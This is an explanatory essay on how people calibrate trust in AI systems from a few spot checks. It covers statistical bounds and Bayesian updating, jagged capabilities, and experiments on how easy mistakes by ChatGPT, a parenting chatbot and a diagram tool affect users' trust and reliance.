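# How individual users form trust in AI from a handful of spot checks

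## What a few checks can show

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants sometimes make mistakes, so users have to decide which answers to accept and which tasks to hand over. Developers and outside researchers publish relevant test results, but most people rely largely on their own experience, which is limited at first. They ask the system a few questions, look at whether the answers seem right, and form an opinion.

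Suppose a user tries a new AI system by asking it ten questions about things she knows. All ten answers are good, and she starts to rely on the system for her work, checking it less and less. If a few assumptions hold, we can use statistics to work out fairly exactly what she has learned from those answers.

Each of her trials is a *spot check*, in which she gives the system one question or task (an *item*) and judges the answer. Her *trust* is her belief about how likely the system is to do a task well. *Reliance* is acting on that belief, for example by accepting an answer, delegating a task or paying for the tool. The system's *failure rate* is the share of a defined set of tasks that it gets wrong. *Calibration* is how closely her trust matches the system's actual success rate on the tasks in question.

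Researchers studying autopilots and factory controllers separated trust from reliance long before chatbots existed. In *Trust in automation*, a review of that work, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because reliance also depends on other things. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it. They give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The user with ten good answers is more likely to trust the AI too much than too little.

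### Ten successes in ten

A system that fails each check with probability *p* passes ten checks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10. That probability is 0.60 for a system that fails 5% of the time and 0.11 for one that fails 20% of the time.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing 10 checks | Chance of passing 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.005 |
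| 20% | 0.11 | below 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.001 | practically zero |

Ten clean checks are strong evidence against a system that fails half the time, but they do little to distinguish a system that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5% of the time, since both will often pass all ten. If the user then delegates 200 tasks, the first system would fail about twice and the second about ten times.

The same formula also shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be after ten correct answers. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate so high that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^10 equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, which is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The "95%" describes the method, which, used repeatedly, gives a bound above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. If one of the ten answers had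 been wrong, the bound would be about 39%.

The rule of three approximates the bound after *n* clean checks as 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For ten checks the rule gives 30%, which is somewhat too high. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 observations, though even at 20 it gives 15% when the exact figure is 14%.

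Eypasch and his co-authors, surgeons in Cologne, were writing for colleagues who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They caution that the bound is the worst case that fits the data, and that a small sample gives a high bound whatever the true risk may be. The same caution applies to AI systems. An excellent system and a mediocre one that both pass ten checks get the same upper bound of 26% on their failure rate.

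Tighter bounds on the failure rate take far more checking than most people will do. A user needs 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%.

### From a bound to a forecast

A user deciding whether to give an AI next week's work probably cares less about the worst case than about what will happen. Bayesian updating is the standard way to forecast this. She starts with a *prior*, which is how likely she thinks each possible success rate is, and revises it as she checks answers.

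When each check ends in success or failure, a Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent this belief. Its two parameters act like counts of imagined earlier successes and failures, and each new answer adds one to the matching count. A person who considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a "uniform" prior) starts with one of each. After ten good answers, the counts are eleven and one, so the expected success rate is 11/12, or about 92%.

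After ten good answers in ten, the chance that the next answer is right is 11/12, but the chance that the next twenty are all right is much lower. If the first is right, the chance for the second rises to 12/13, then to 13/14 for the third, and so on up to 30/31 for the twentieth. Multiplying these fractions together cancels nearly everything and leaves 11/31, or about 35%, so at least one of the next twenty answers will probably be wrong.

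By the same calculation, the expected success rate after nine good answers is 10/11, or 91%. A tenth good answer raises it by less than one percentage point, while a bad one lowers it to 10/12, or 83%. Reacting more strongly to one mistake than to one success can therefore be reasonable, whether or not the mistake was on something easy.

These estimates depend on the prior, especially when the checks have found no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several priors that statisticians regard as neutral. After ten observations without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate ranged from close to zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior, with the uniform prior giving the highest value. The chance of twenty more good answers also changes, from 35% under the uniform prior to 58% under the Jeffreys prior, a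 common alternative that starts with half a success and half a failure.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should base the prior on what they know. The uniform prior gives even odds that a system fails more than half the time, which hardly anyone would believe of a leading chatbot today. Suppose the user has read that systems of this kind get about 95% of such tasks right, and counts this as twenty earlier checks, nineteen of them successful. Her ten good answers then raise the expected success rate from 95% to 96.7%, and the chance of twenty correct answers in a row from 49% to 59%. These gains are modest because most of her trust comes from what she had read. If that was about different tasks, ten checks will do little to correct it.

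### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These figures hold only if the checks are independent, come from the same range of tasks the user will later give the system, and are graded correctly, and if the system stays the same. Ordinary use can violate each of these conditions. People often try several versions of one question in a row, so one success makes the next more likely. They check with whatever comes to mind, or with a puzzle they saw online, and later use the system for quite different work. When they do not know the right answer, they may count a plausible wrong one as a success. Companies also replace the model behind a familiar name. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its tests because requests for it now went to the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash.

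The first two conditions matter more because AI systems are better at some tasks than others. They fail some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard. This unevenness is called *jaggedness*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of "jagged intelligence", and the phrase has spread from there.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) gives an extreme example. It contains 85 picture puzzles that require looking back and forth over an image, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting the separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models working without tools, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and programming at the time, solved 3.5%. The makers of both models have since released newer ones, so these scores are dated. But a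 user who had spot-checked Fable 5 on programming that summer would have had no warning that it did so badly on these puzzles.

Results from Kelly and colleagues at Google, dated November 2026, cover simpler material. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, with tasks such as counting mugs in a photograph, reading the colours of letters on a sign, and following a formatting rule. At least three out of four people had solved the opening prompt of each family. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to get a whole family right on sixteen tries, four for each prompt, the same five averaged 85.8%. The team kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so these results don't give failure rates for everyday work. People working without tools got 91% of the opening prompts right.

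The two model figures together show that the mistakes cluster in certain families. A model with a 97% success rate that made its errors at random would get all sixteen tries right about 61% of the time. The top models did this much more often, because they made no errors in most of the other families. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers across all 18 models in the study involved visual perception.

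When a system's failures cluster by kind of task, a spot check can become more or less informative. Suppose a system always fails on 5% of the kinds of task it meets and never fails on the rest. Ten questions of one kind then amount to a single check, and the system passes all ten with probability 0.95, compared with 0.60 if the checks were independent. The user learns almost nothing about other kinds of task, but if she only needs that one kind, she can learn from a single trial whether the system will always succeed at it. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and independent failures. In every family, the top five models got at least one try right, so they were failing at tasks they could sometimes do, and one success on a task does not guarantee the next.

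Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of information. Users care about reliability on the task at hand but usually see only rough signals of overall quality. In his economic model, a system is accurate near certain points in the space of possible tasks and less accurate in the gaps between them. He compares this to a bridge with one span of two metres and another of eight. The average span is five metres, but a person crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long one, so the span she is on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. In the same way, a task picked at random is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Gans assumes that the gaps are scattered at random and does not measure them in any actual product. Still, his model suggests a reason to be wary of checking with stock questions, which are probably close to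 the points where the system is accurate.

The unevenness may also be taking a form that spot checks are less likely to catch. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of large projects before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and finds it mostly in taste and judgment. When he asked for a website recreating a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, he found no major errors of fact, but the first version was dull and the second childish, and the model detected neither problem until he pointed it out. A user who marks ten answers right or wrong would miss faults like these. Simple errors still occur, judging by the Google team's results from the same month, but they have become rare enough that ten checks will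 often find none.

### Why ten answers feel like enough

In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people expect a small random sample to resemble the population it comes from much more closely than it usually does. They called this belief in the law of small numbers, after the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages settle near the true value as a sample grows. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same bias in experiments that paid people for accuracy. Participants overestimated how often a short series of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails. They also underestimated how reliably large samples come out close to balanced.

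A user who holds this belief expects a system that fails 20% of the time to get about two answers wrong in any ten she checks. If she finds no errors in ten, she rules out such a system, although it would get all ten right about one time in nine. But Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people adjusted their beliefs about a simulated AI assistant only about half as far as the Beta calculation prescribes. The two findings can both be true because the tasks differ. The coin-flip participants knew the odds and had to imagine samples, whereas those working with the assistant saw the sample and had to estimate the odds. A user who has seen ten good answers is also estimating odds from a sample, so the coin-flip results alone cannot establish that she will trust the system too much.

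## How people read easy mistakes in maths problems and parenting advice

The Beta calculation only counts successes and failures, so a wrong answer to a primary-school sum lowers the estimate as much as a wrong answer to a university exam question. Most people would react more strongly to the mistake in the sum. A person who can't do simple sums is probably bad at maths in general, and it is natural to think the same of an AI system.

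In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term *human projection* for the assumption that what predicts a person's performance also predicts an AI system's. They compare it to hearing a non-native speaker make a basic grammar mistake and concluding that she is poorly educated. That conclusion might be fair for a native speaker, but grammar that is basic to a native speaker may not be basic to someone who learned the language later.

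An item's *human difficulty* is the share of people who get it wrong. An *easy mistake* is an AI failure on an item of low human difficulty. The experiments test how people react to easy mistakes, first with school maths problems and then with a chatbot that answers parents' questions.

### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

The theory starts from what Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model. In this model, each agent (a person or an AI system) has a single level of ability and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Most modern standardized tests use models of this kind to estimate students' ability.

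Suppose that able agents pass easy items 95% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, while weak agents pass 60% and 10%. An observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be able or weak. If 100 able agents and 100 weak ones try an easy item, 5 able agents and 40 weak ones fail, so an agent that fails has an 11% chance of being able. On a hard item, 50 able agents and 90 weak ones fail, so the chance is 36%. An easy failure should therefore lower the observer's confidence in the agent more than a hard one.

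Successes, by contrast, are more informative on hard items. Passing a hard item raises the chance of an able agent to 83%, while passing an easy one raises it only to 61%, because most weak agents pass easy items too.

The observer then applies her new opinion of the agent to every other task. At first, she gives the agent a 30% chance of passing a hard item. That estimate falls to 14% if she sees the agent fail an easy item, and to 24% if she sees it fail a different hard one.

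The example meets a general condition with two parts. The ratio of able agents' success rate to weak agents' must be higher on hard items (here 5) than on easy ones (1.6). The ratio of their failure rates must also be higher on hard items (five ninths) than on easy ones (one eighth). The February 2025 version of the paper prints the second inequality backwards, but its predictions require the direction given here.

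The condition doesn't hold for every task. If a four-option question is so hard that everybody guesses, able and weak agents both pass 25% of the time, so a pass is no evidence of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux restrict the model to tasks of roughly school level and note that the inequalities would reverse for tasks that even very able agents always fail.

So far this is a reasonable way to judge people. Projection comes in when the observer judges an AI system and has to decide which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that she mixes two things:

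perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

Here *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). If 20% of people fail an item and the AI fails it 60% of the time, an observer with *λ* = 0.75 expects the AI to fail it 30% of the time. In the paper's model, *λ* comes from the observer's uncertainty. She first guesses that a task is as hard for the AI as it is for people, then receives a noisy signal of its true difficulty for the AI. If the noise has variance *s*² and her first guess has variance *h*², then *λ* = *s*²/(*s*² + *h*²). Someone who knows little about AI gets a noisy signal, so she relies heavily on how hard the task is for people.

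This reasoning goes wrong when an item's difficulty for people is unrelated to whether the AI gets it right. Suppose a good AI system passes 80% of items and a poor one passes 40%, however hard people find them. The poor system is then three times as likely to fail any item, so one failure should lower an observer's confidence that the system is good from 50% to 25%. The table compares these correct conclusions with those of an observer who applies the earlier figures for able and weak agents.

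| What the observer sees | Chance that the system is good, judged by human difficulty | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy item | 11% | 25% |
| Fails a hard item | 36% | 25% |
| Passes an easy item | 61% | 67% |
| Passes a hard item | 83% | 67% |

A user who assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as people do judges it too harshly when it fails an easy task and too leniently when it fails a hard one. She is also too impressed when it succeeds at a hard task. This projection can therefore make people trust an AI system too much or too little, depending on which tasks they try first.

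### Predicting ChatGPT's maths answers

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international study that tests school students in maths and science. More than half were for 8th grade, and the rest were for 4th grade or high school. To measure how hard each problem was for people, they had adults recruited online solve them, collecting about 40 answers per problem on average. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

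People solved 67% of the maths problems and ChatGPT solved 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, and its accuracy had no significant correlation with how hard people found them. People did better than ChatGPT on the easiest tenth of the problems, solving about 95%, but they solved only 21% of the hardest tenth.

In December 2023, researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. Neither group knew about the other, so the design did not prompt anyone to compare AI with people.

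On average, the participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, which was almost exactly correct. But they were wrong about which ones, since their estimates fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to around 65% on the hardest. Each extra ten points of human difficulty lowered the estimate for ChatGPT by 3.2 points, about half the drop in the estimate for a person.

The gentler slope might mean that people project only partly, or that they project fully but think ChatGPT is better at maths than most people, since a very able agent's performance drops less on hard problems. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' estimates fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, close to the figure for ChatGPT, which favours the second explanation.

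Another part of the experiment tested how seeing one answer changes trust, with 809 people judging ChatGPT and 231 judging a person. Each participant estimated the chance that the agent had solved a particular hard problem. They then saw the agent's answer, marked right or wrong, to a different problem that was either very easy or very hard for people. After seeing it, they estimated the agent's chance on the original problem again.

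As the ability model predicts, an easy mistake lowered trust in ChatGPT more than a hard one, and a hard success raised it more than an easy one. Given how far apart the easy and hard problems were, the reported slopes imply a difference of about 5 percentage points for mistakes and about 13 for successes. For trust in people, the same calculation gives 11 and 16 points.

Dreyfuss and Raux offer two possible reasons for the difference. Participants may have thought that a problem's difficulty matters less when judging ability from a failure than from a success. Or they may also have generalized directly between similar problems. They always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a hard success was evidence of ability and also came from a similar problem, whereas an easy failure came from a less similar one.

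Five points is a modest penalty for an easy mistake, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no significant penalty in what people would pay to use an AI tool. In the maths experiment, difficulty affected trust mostly because people gave ChatGPT more credit for solving hard problems. The user with ten good answers, if some were to questions she would find hard herself, may therefore conclude that the system is reliable on everything easier, which would be wrong for a system like ChatGPT 3.5.

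### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux worked out how someone who projects fully would divide work between people and AI after seeing many of the AI's answers. She would end up giving the AI all of the work or none of it, even when a mixture is best.

Suppose a manager has easy tasks and hard tasks to assign. People succeed at 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeds at 66% of both, so it is best to give people the easy tasks and the AI the hard ones. If she starts this way, she sees the AI do far better on hard tasks than people do and decides that it is far more able. In the ability model, a more able agent is at least as good at every task. Under the Rasch model, a simple formula for scoring tests, an AI that succeeds at 66% of the hard tasks would be expected to succeed at 96% of the easy ones. She therefore gives the AI the easy tasks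 too.

If she had instead tried the AI only on easy tasks, she would have seen it get 66% of them right, compared with 78% for people. She would have decided that it was less able than people, expected it to get only 14% of the hard tasks right, and stopped using it. But the AI would have done almost three times as well as people on the hard tasks.

The manager who uses AI for everything does not go back to people for the easy tasks after seeing the disappointing results, because she is trying to explain everything she sees with one level of ability. The level that fits best implies success rates of about 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. Neither figure matches the results, but both are higher than people's success rates, so she still thinks the AI is the better choice for both.

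Dreyfuss and Raux prove the general result using the Berk-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a person makes the choice that looks best given her beliefs, and of all the beliefs she is willing to consider, hers best fit the results of that choice. With full projection, using AI for only one type of task is never an equilibrium. Using it for neither type is always an equilibrium, since a manager who never uses AI gets no evidence that could change her mind. Using it for both is an equilibrium if its two success rates, taken together, are high enough. In an extension where AI improves over time, a manager who projects starts using it later than she should and then gives it tasks that people still do better.

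The weak assumption is that the user never doubts the ability model. After 30 easy tasks, she would have expected about 27 successes but seen about 20, and someone who tallied each type of task separately would notice the gap.

In the next experiment, participants went through 60 maths problems, half easy for people and half hard, with colours marking the two types. They gave each problem to either a random person or the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. This gave them a chance to notice the success rates, which were the same as in the example above. At the end, for a larger bonus, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each type.

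The study also tested the prediction that people would project less onto an AI that seemed less human. Half the participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to a human being. Both groups saw the same ChatGPT answers.

After 60 problems, 34% of the people who met Morgan chose the AI for both types of problem, compared with 15% of those who met the black box. Most people in both groups made the best choice, which was to use the AI only for the hard problems, but the share was lower with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

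The headline figures come from a small sample of 117 people, and the difference between 34% and 15% is 20 people against 9. *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024) had registered a plan for 300 to 320 participants, which matches an earlier sample of 309 people. In that sample too, fewer people chose the AI for everything when it appeared as a black box, but the best choice was no more common. Many participants seem to have misjudged which type of problem people found harder. The smaller sample came later and added the labels "grade school" and "high school".

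It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from projection. The human-like presentation raised trust in general, and someone with a higher opinion of the AI would also be more likely to use it for everything. Before the first problem, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box 75%. By the end, both groups had largely learned that the AI did about equally well on the two types of problem. But participants still rated Morgan about as good as people on the easy problems (71% against 72%), and the black box eight points worse than people.

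Dreyfuss and Raux have two answers to this. First, the difference in choices remained about as large when they adjusted for participants' initial beliefs. Second, in the larger sample, people who rated Morgan highly on one type of problem tended to rate it highly on the other, whereas final opinions of the black box on the two types were nearly unrelated. One would expect this pattern if a human-like presentation encourages people to think in terms of a single ability. The experiment still cannot cleanly separate this effect from a general rise in trust.

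This experiment used success rates chosen to tempt people into using AI too much. Raux's plan mentions an optional second version, if time and budget allowed, to test the opposite error of rejecting AI for everything, but the 2025 paper presents only the first. An early easy mistake would be more likely to cause that opposite error, and the same researchers' study of parents comes closer to testing it.

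### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

ParentData.org, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster, offers parents a chatbot called Dewey. Dewey compares each question with a stock of prepared ones and, if the closest match is close enough, shows its answer rather than composing a new one. People have checked all these answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux explains that such chatbots use a question's wording as a stand-in for its meaning. Two questions that any parent would read as the same can therefore get different answers.

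This made it possible to vary how strange a wrong answer looked while keeping its usefulness about the same. The researchers searched about 2,200 real exchanges for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing and Dewey had misunderstood both. When two users asked about the best car seat, for example, Dewey told one where in the car to install a seat and told the other about brands of baby food. When two users asked whether chicken salad is safe during pregnancy, it gave one advice about salad and the other advice about chicken liver.

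One group of parents then scored the usefulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Another group estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way. The experiment used this estimate as its measure of human difficulty. The median estimate was 13% for the advice on installing a car seat and 0.5% for the baby food advice. The final set contained five pairs in which the two answers had the same median usefulness, either 1 or 2, but clearly different ratings for reasonableness.

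The main experiment involved 905 people in the United States who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable mistakes for 451 participants and the less reasonable ones for the other 454. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

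Participants' estimates of the success rate and their trust ratings both fell after the useless answers, but they fell further for those who saw the less reasonable mistakes. The drop was 80% larger for the estimates and 75% larger for the trust ratings. After the first useless answer, the two groups' estimates already differed by about 14 percentage points.

Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Participants' internet addresses in Dewey's records suggest that 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it over the next three weeks, or about 6 people and 15 people. With so few users, the result for later use is fragile, while the result for the choice of link is much firmer.

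In all five pairs, the more reasonable answer scored slightly higher for usefulness, by an average of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant individually, and the researchers adjusted for usefulness, but it could still explain a little of the gap in trust. It is unlikely to explain most of it. Neither answer told the parent which car seat to buy, and it's hard to see why advice on installing one would raise trust by 14 points except that the mistake looks more sensible.

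Dewey also differs from general chatbots, which write their own answers and can get the facts wrong. The experiment shows how people react to a misunderstood question, but they may react differently to a false statement about medicine.

### When an easy mistake is good evidence

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. Its score of 82% and its even spread of failures describe one system in 2023, so they cannot show how well the difficulty of a problem for humans predicts the mistakes of current systems. The findings about expectations, delegation and parents' reactions concern people, so they don't become outdated just because a better model comes out. They may still have aged, because only 24% of the people who judged ChatGPT in the belief-updating experiment reported having interacted with AI, and experience could reduce projection.

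Whether projection misleads people depends on the system they are judging, and this was already true in 2023. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the maths problems to Google's Bard. Its success rate fell by about 3 points for every ten-point increase in human difficulty, almost exactly the slope that participants had expected from ChatGPT. People with those expectations would have been wrong about how ChatGPT's mistakes were distributed but right about Bard's, although they would have overestimated Bard's overall accuracy.

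On the paper's fitted line, GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, fails about 2% of the problems that everyone solves and about 10% of those that 80% of people get wrong. Suppose a user doesn't know whether she is dealing with GPT-4 or with a system like ChatGPT 3.5 that fails 18% of problems of every kind. If she starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a mistake on an easy problem lowers the chance that it is GPT-4 to 10%, while a mistake on a hard one lowers it only to 36%. These figures are rough, because the slope for GPT-4 is small and uncertain. But they show that an easy mistake can be strong evidence of a weaker system, even if that system fails easy and hard problems equally often, because better systems rarely make easy mistakes.

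The same reasoning applies to the parents. Both sets of useless answers came from Dewey, so the difference in trust cannot reflect a difference in its quality. But the parents did not know how good Dewey was and had to judge that from its answers. If poor chatbots confuse car seats with baby food more often than good ones do, the parents were right to take that mistake more seriously. Most of Dewey's answers rated highly for usefulness, which shows that a good chatbot can make strange mistakes. The experiment did not compare chatbots, so it cannot show how much more often, if at all, poor ones make them.

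A mistake on an easy problem is poor evidence for choosing between the leading systems if they all make it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 failed Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles, which people found easy, at similarly high rates. If a user couldn't tell which of the two she was using, seeing one failure would raise the probability that it was Fable 5 from 50% to only 52%. She would also be wrong to conclude from the failure that the system was bad at programming.

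A user who sees an AI miscount the objects in a photograph would be right to stop giving it that kind of picture. A mistake on an easy task can be excellent evidence about similar tasks, whatever it shows about general ability. Kelly and colleagues found that mistakes tend to cluster by kind of task, so the miscount is a better reason to check the AI's answer about the next photograph than to distrust its summary of a contract.

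Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. Most users know little about how an AI system works or what it was trained on, and how a person would do is at least a familiar starting point. Learning about each kind of task separately avoids false generalizations, but it takes many more trials, and a user may give up on a helpful tool before she has learned what it does well. Projection is a better shortcut the more closely the system's successes match what people find easy.

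In the interview with MIT IDE, Raux suggests that developers should train AI systems to account for how much each kind of mistake damages trust, as well as to maximize the share of good answers. A system trained this way would make fewer mistakes that look absurd to people, and users could predict it better from a few checks. But the experiment with parents illustrates a risk. Participants who saw the more reasonable mistakes trusted the chatbot more, even though the two answers they received were about as useless as those the other participants received. If training removed only the absurd mistakes, trust could rise by more than the system had improved.

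## An experiment that found no clear penalty for easy mistakes

In an experiment that Anthis and colleagues presented in April 2026, 577 adults in the United States bid about the same for an AI tool whether they had seen it make mistakes on easy tasks or on hard ones. Lower bids after easy mistakes would have suggested that those mistakes damage trust more. The researchers had expected easy mistakes to put people off more, and they had registered their hypotheses before collecting any data.

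### Ten diagrams, then a bid

The tool turned written requests into diagrams like those in project plans and slide presentations. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams. Each time, they saw a sketch of the diagram and a request that another user had supposedly written, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw what it produced. They earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The diagrams ranged in complexity from three nodes in a straight line to seven nodes with a fork or some other variation.

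The researchers chose in advance which diagrams the tool would get wrong. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. In the group with five easy errors, for example, the tool failed on the five simplest diagrams and drew the five most complex ones correctly. Some participants saw the diagrams in roughly increasing order of difficulty, and the others in roughly decreasing order. Afterwards, participants saw a summary with the percentage of attempts that had failed.

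They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on eight new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if it came out right. For each diagram, the participant entered the most she would pay for an attempt, and the computer drew a random price. If her bid was at least as high as the price, she paid the price and wrote a request for the tool. Otherwise she kept her money and got no attempt. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method.

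The method rewards honest bids because her bid affects only whether she buys, while a random draw sets the price. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 30 cents on average. Her best bid is then 30 cents. If she bids 40 cents, she may pay 35 cents for the attempt, and if she bids 20 cents, she may miss the chance to buy it for 25.

But being slightly off costs her very little. If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, a bid *d* cents too high or too low reduces her expected earnings by *d*²/100 cents, so a bid five cents off costs her a quarter of a cent. Participants therefore had a reason to bid honestly but little reason to bid precisely, and their bids were likely to be noisy.

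### More errors lowered the bids

People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Both drops were statistically significant but small. A bidder who cares only about average winnings and bids 27 cents for a 50-cent prize acts as if her chance of success is 54%, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The success rate people saw from the tool fell much further, from 90% to 50%.

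Some of this gap is reasonable. Participants had to write the requests themselves, so even a perfect tool might have failed them, and people who dislike risk bid less than an attempt is worth on average. Biswas and colleagues also found that people revise their beliefs about an AI assistant less than they should. Because these bids responded only weakly to a large change in accuracy, they are poorly suited to detecting smaller effects.

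The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones. This difference was in the direction Anthis and colleagues had predicted, but it was not significant (*p* = 0.161). If difficulty made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 16% of the time. The researchers had also expected the penalty to grow with several errors, but it did not.

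Another of their predictions had a significant result, but it is weak evidence about easy mistakes. They predicted that errors on easy tasks would be "at least as bad" as two additional errors on hard ones, allowing a margin of five cents. The bids met this test for three easy errors against five hard ones, and narrowly missed it for one against three. But two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents overall, so people who had seen three errors would have bid less than five cents more than those who had seen five, even if difficulty did not matter.

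Easy errors did have a small effect on what people said they expected from AI. Participants responded to statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task. Relative to their starting scores, people who had seen easy errors ended up 0.09 points lower than people who had seen hard ones (*p* = 0.036). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The statements were also about AI in general, so they don't measure trust in this particular tool.

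### What the null result leaves open

A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Using pilot data, the researchers calculated that their sample gave them a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, or about five cents. The entire drop in bids between one error and five was only slightly larger than that. They had planned for a large penalty and could easily have missed a small one.

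The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about one cent in the opposite direction to three or four cents in the predicted direction. At the upper end, making the errors on easy tasks would do more harm than making two more errors. If the true penalty equaled the observed one, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in four. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,600 participants.

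The null result is therefore compatible with the experiment in which people judged ChatGPT's maths answers. There, an easy mistake lowered people's judgments by an extra five points, which would be worth 2.5 cents of a 50-cent prize if bids reflected it fully. But the bids in this study changed by only roughly six cents for a 40-point difference in the tool's accuracy, and at that rate the effect would be less than one cent. The 14-point gap among the parents who used Dewey would be worth seven cents if bids reflected it fully, and this study would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size. At the weaker rate, the gap would be worth only about two cents.

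### What earlier experiments measured

In two psychology experiments published in 2006, people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the other, it made both misses and false alarms, either on difficult trials alone or on easy and difficult ones. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall.

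*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler task. Participants read 30 sentences that shoppers had written about a product they wanted, each labelled "laptop" or "jacket", and said whether the label was correct. To measure difficulty, the researchers had first asked 54 other people to label a pool of sentences. All of them labelled the easy sentences correctly, such as one asking for "lots of pockets and a hood too", and about 70% to 80% labelled the difficult ones correctly. The rest, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", were practically impossible, since only 40% to 60% chose the correct label.

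Three groups of 45 people each saw eight wrong labels, so the true accuracy was always 73%. The researchers put all eight on easy sentences for one group, on difficult sentences for another and on impossible sentences for the third. When asked afterwards how many labels had been right, the groups estimated 66%, 73% and 78% on average, respectively.

Most of this apparent penalty for easy mistakes probably comes from which mistakes people noticed. Nobody told the participants which labels were wrong. Their answers during the task suggest that they caught nearly all the mistakes on easy sentences, but accepted about half of those on difficult sentences and nearly two thirds of those on impossible ones. Several said they went along with the label when in doubt.

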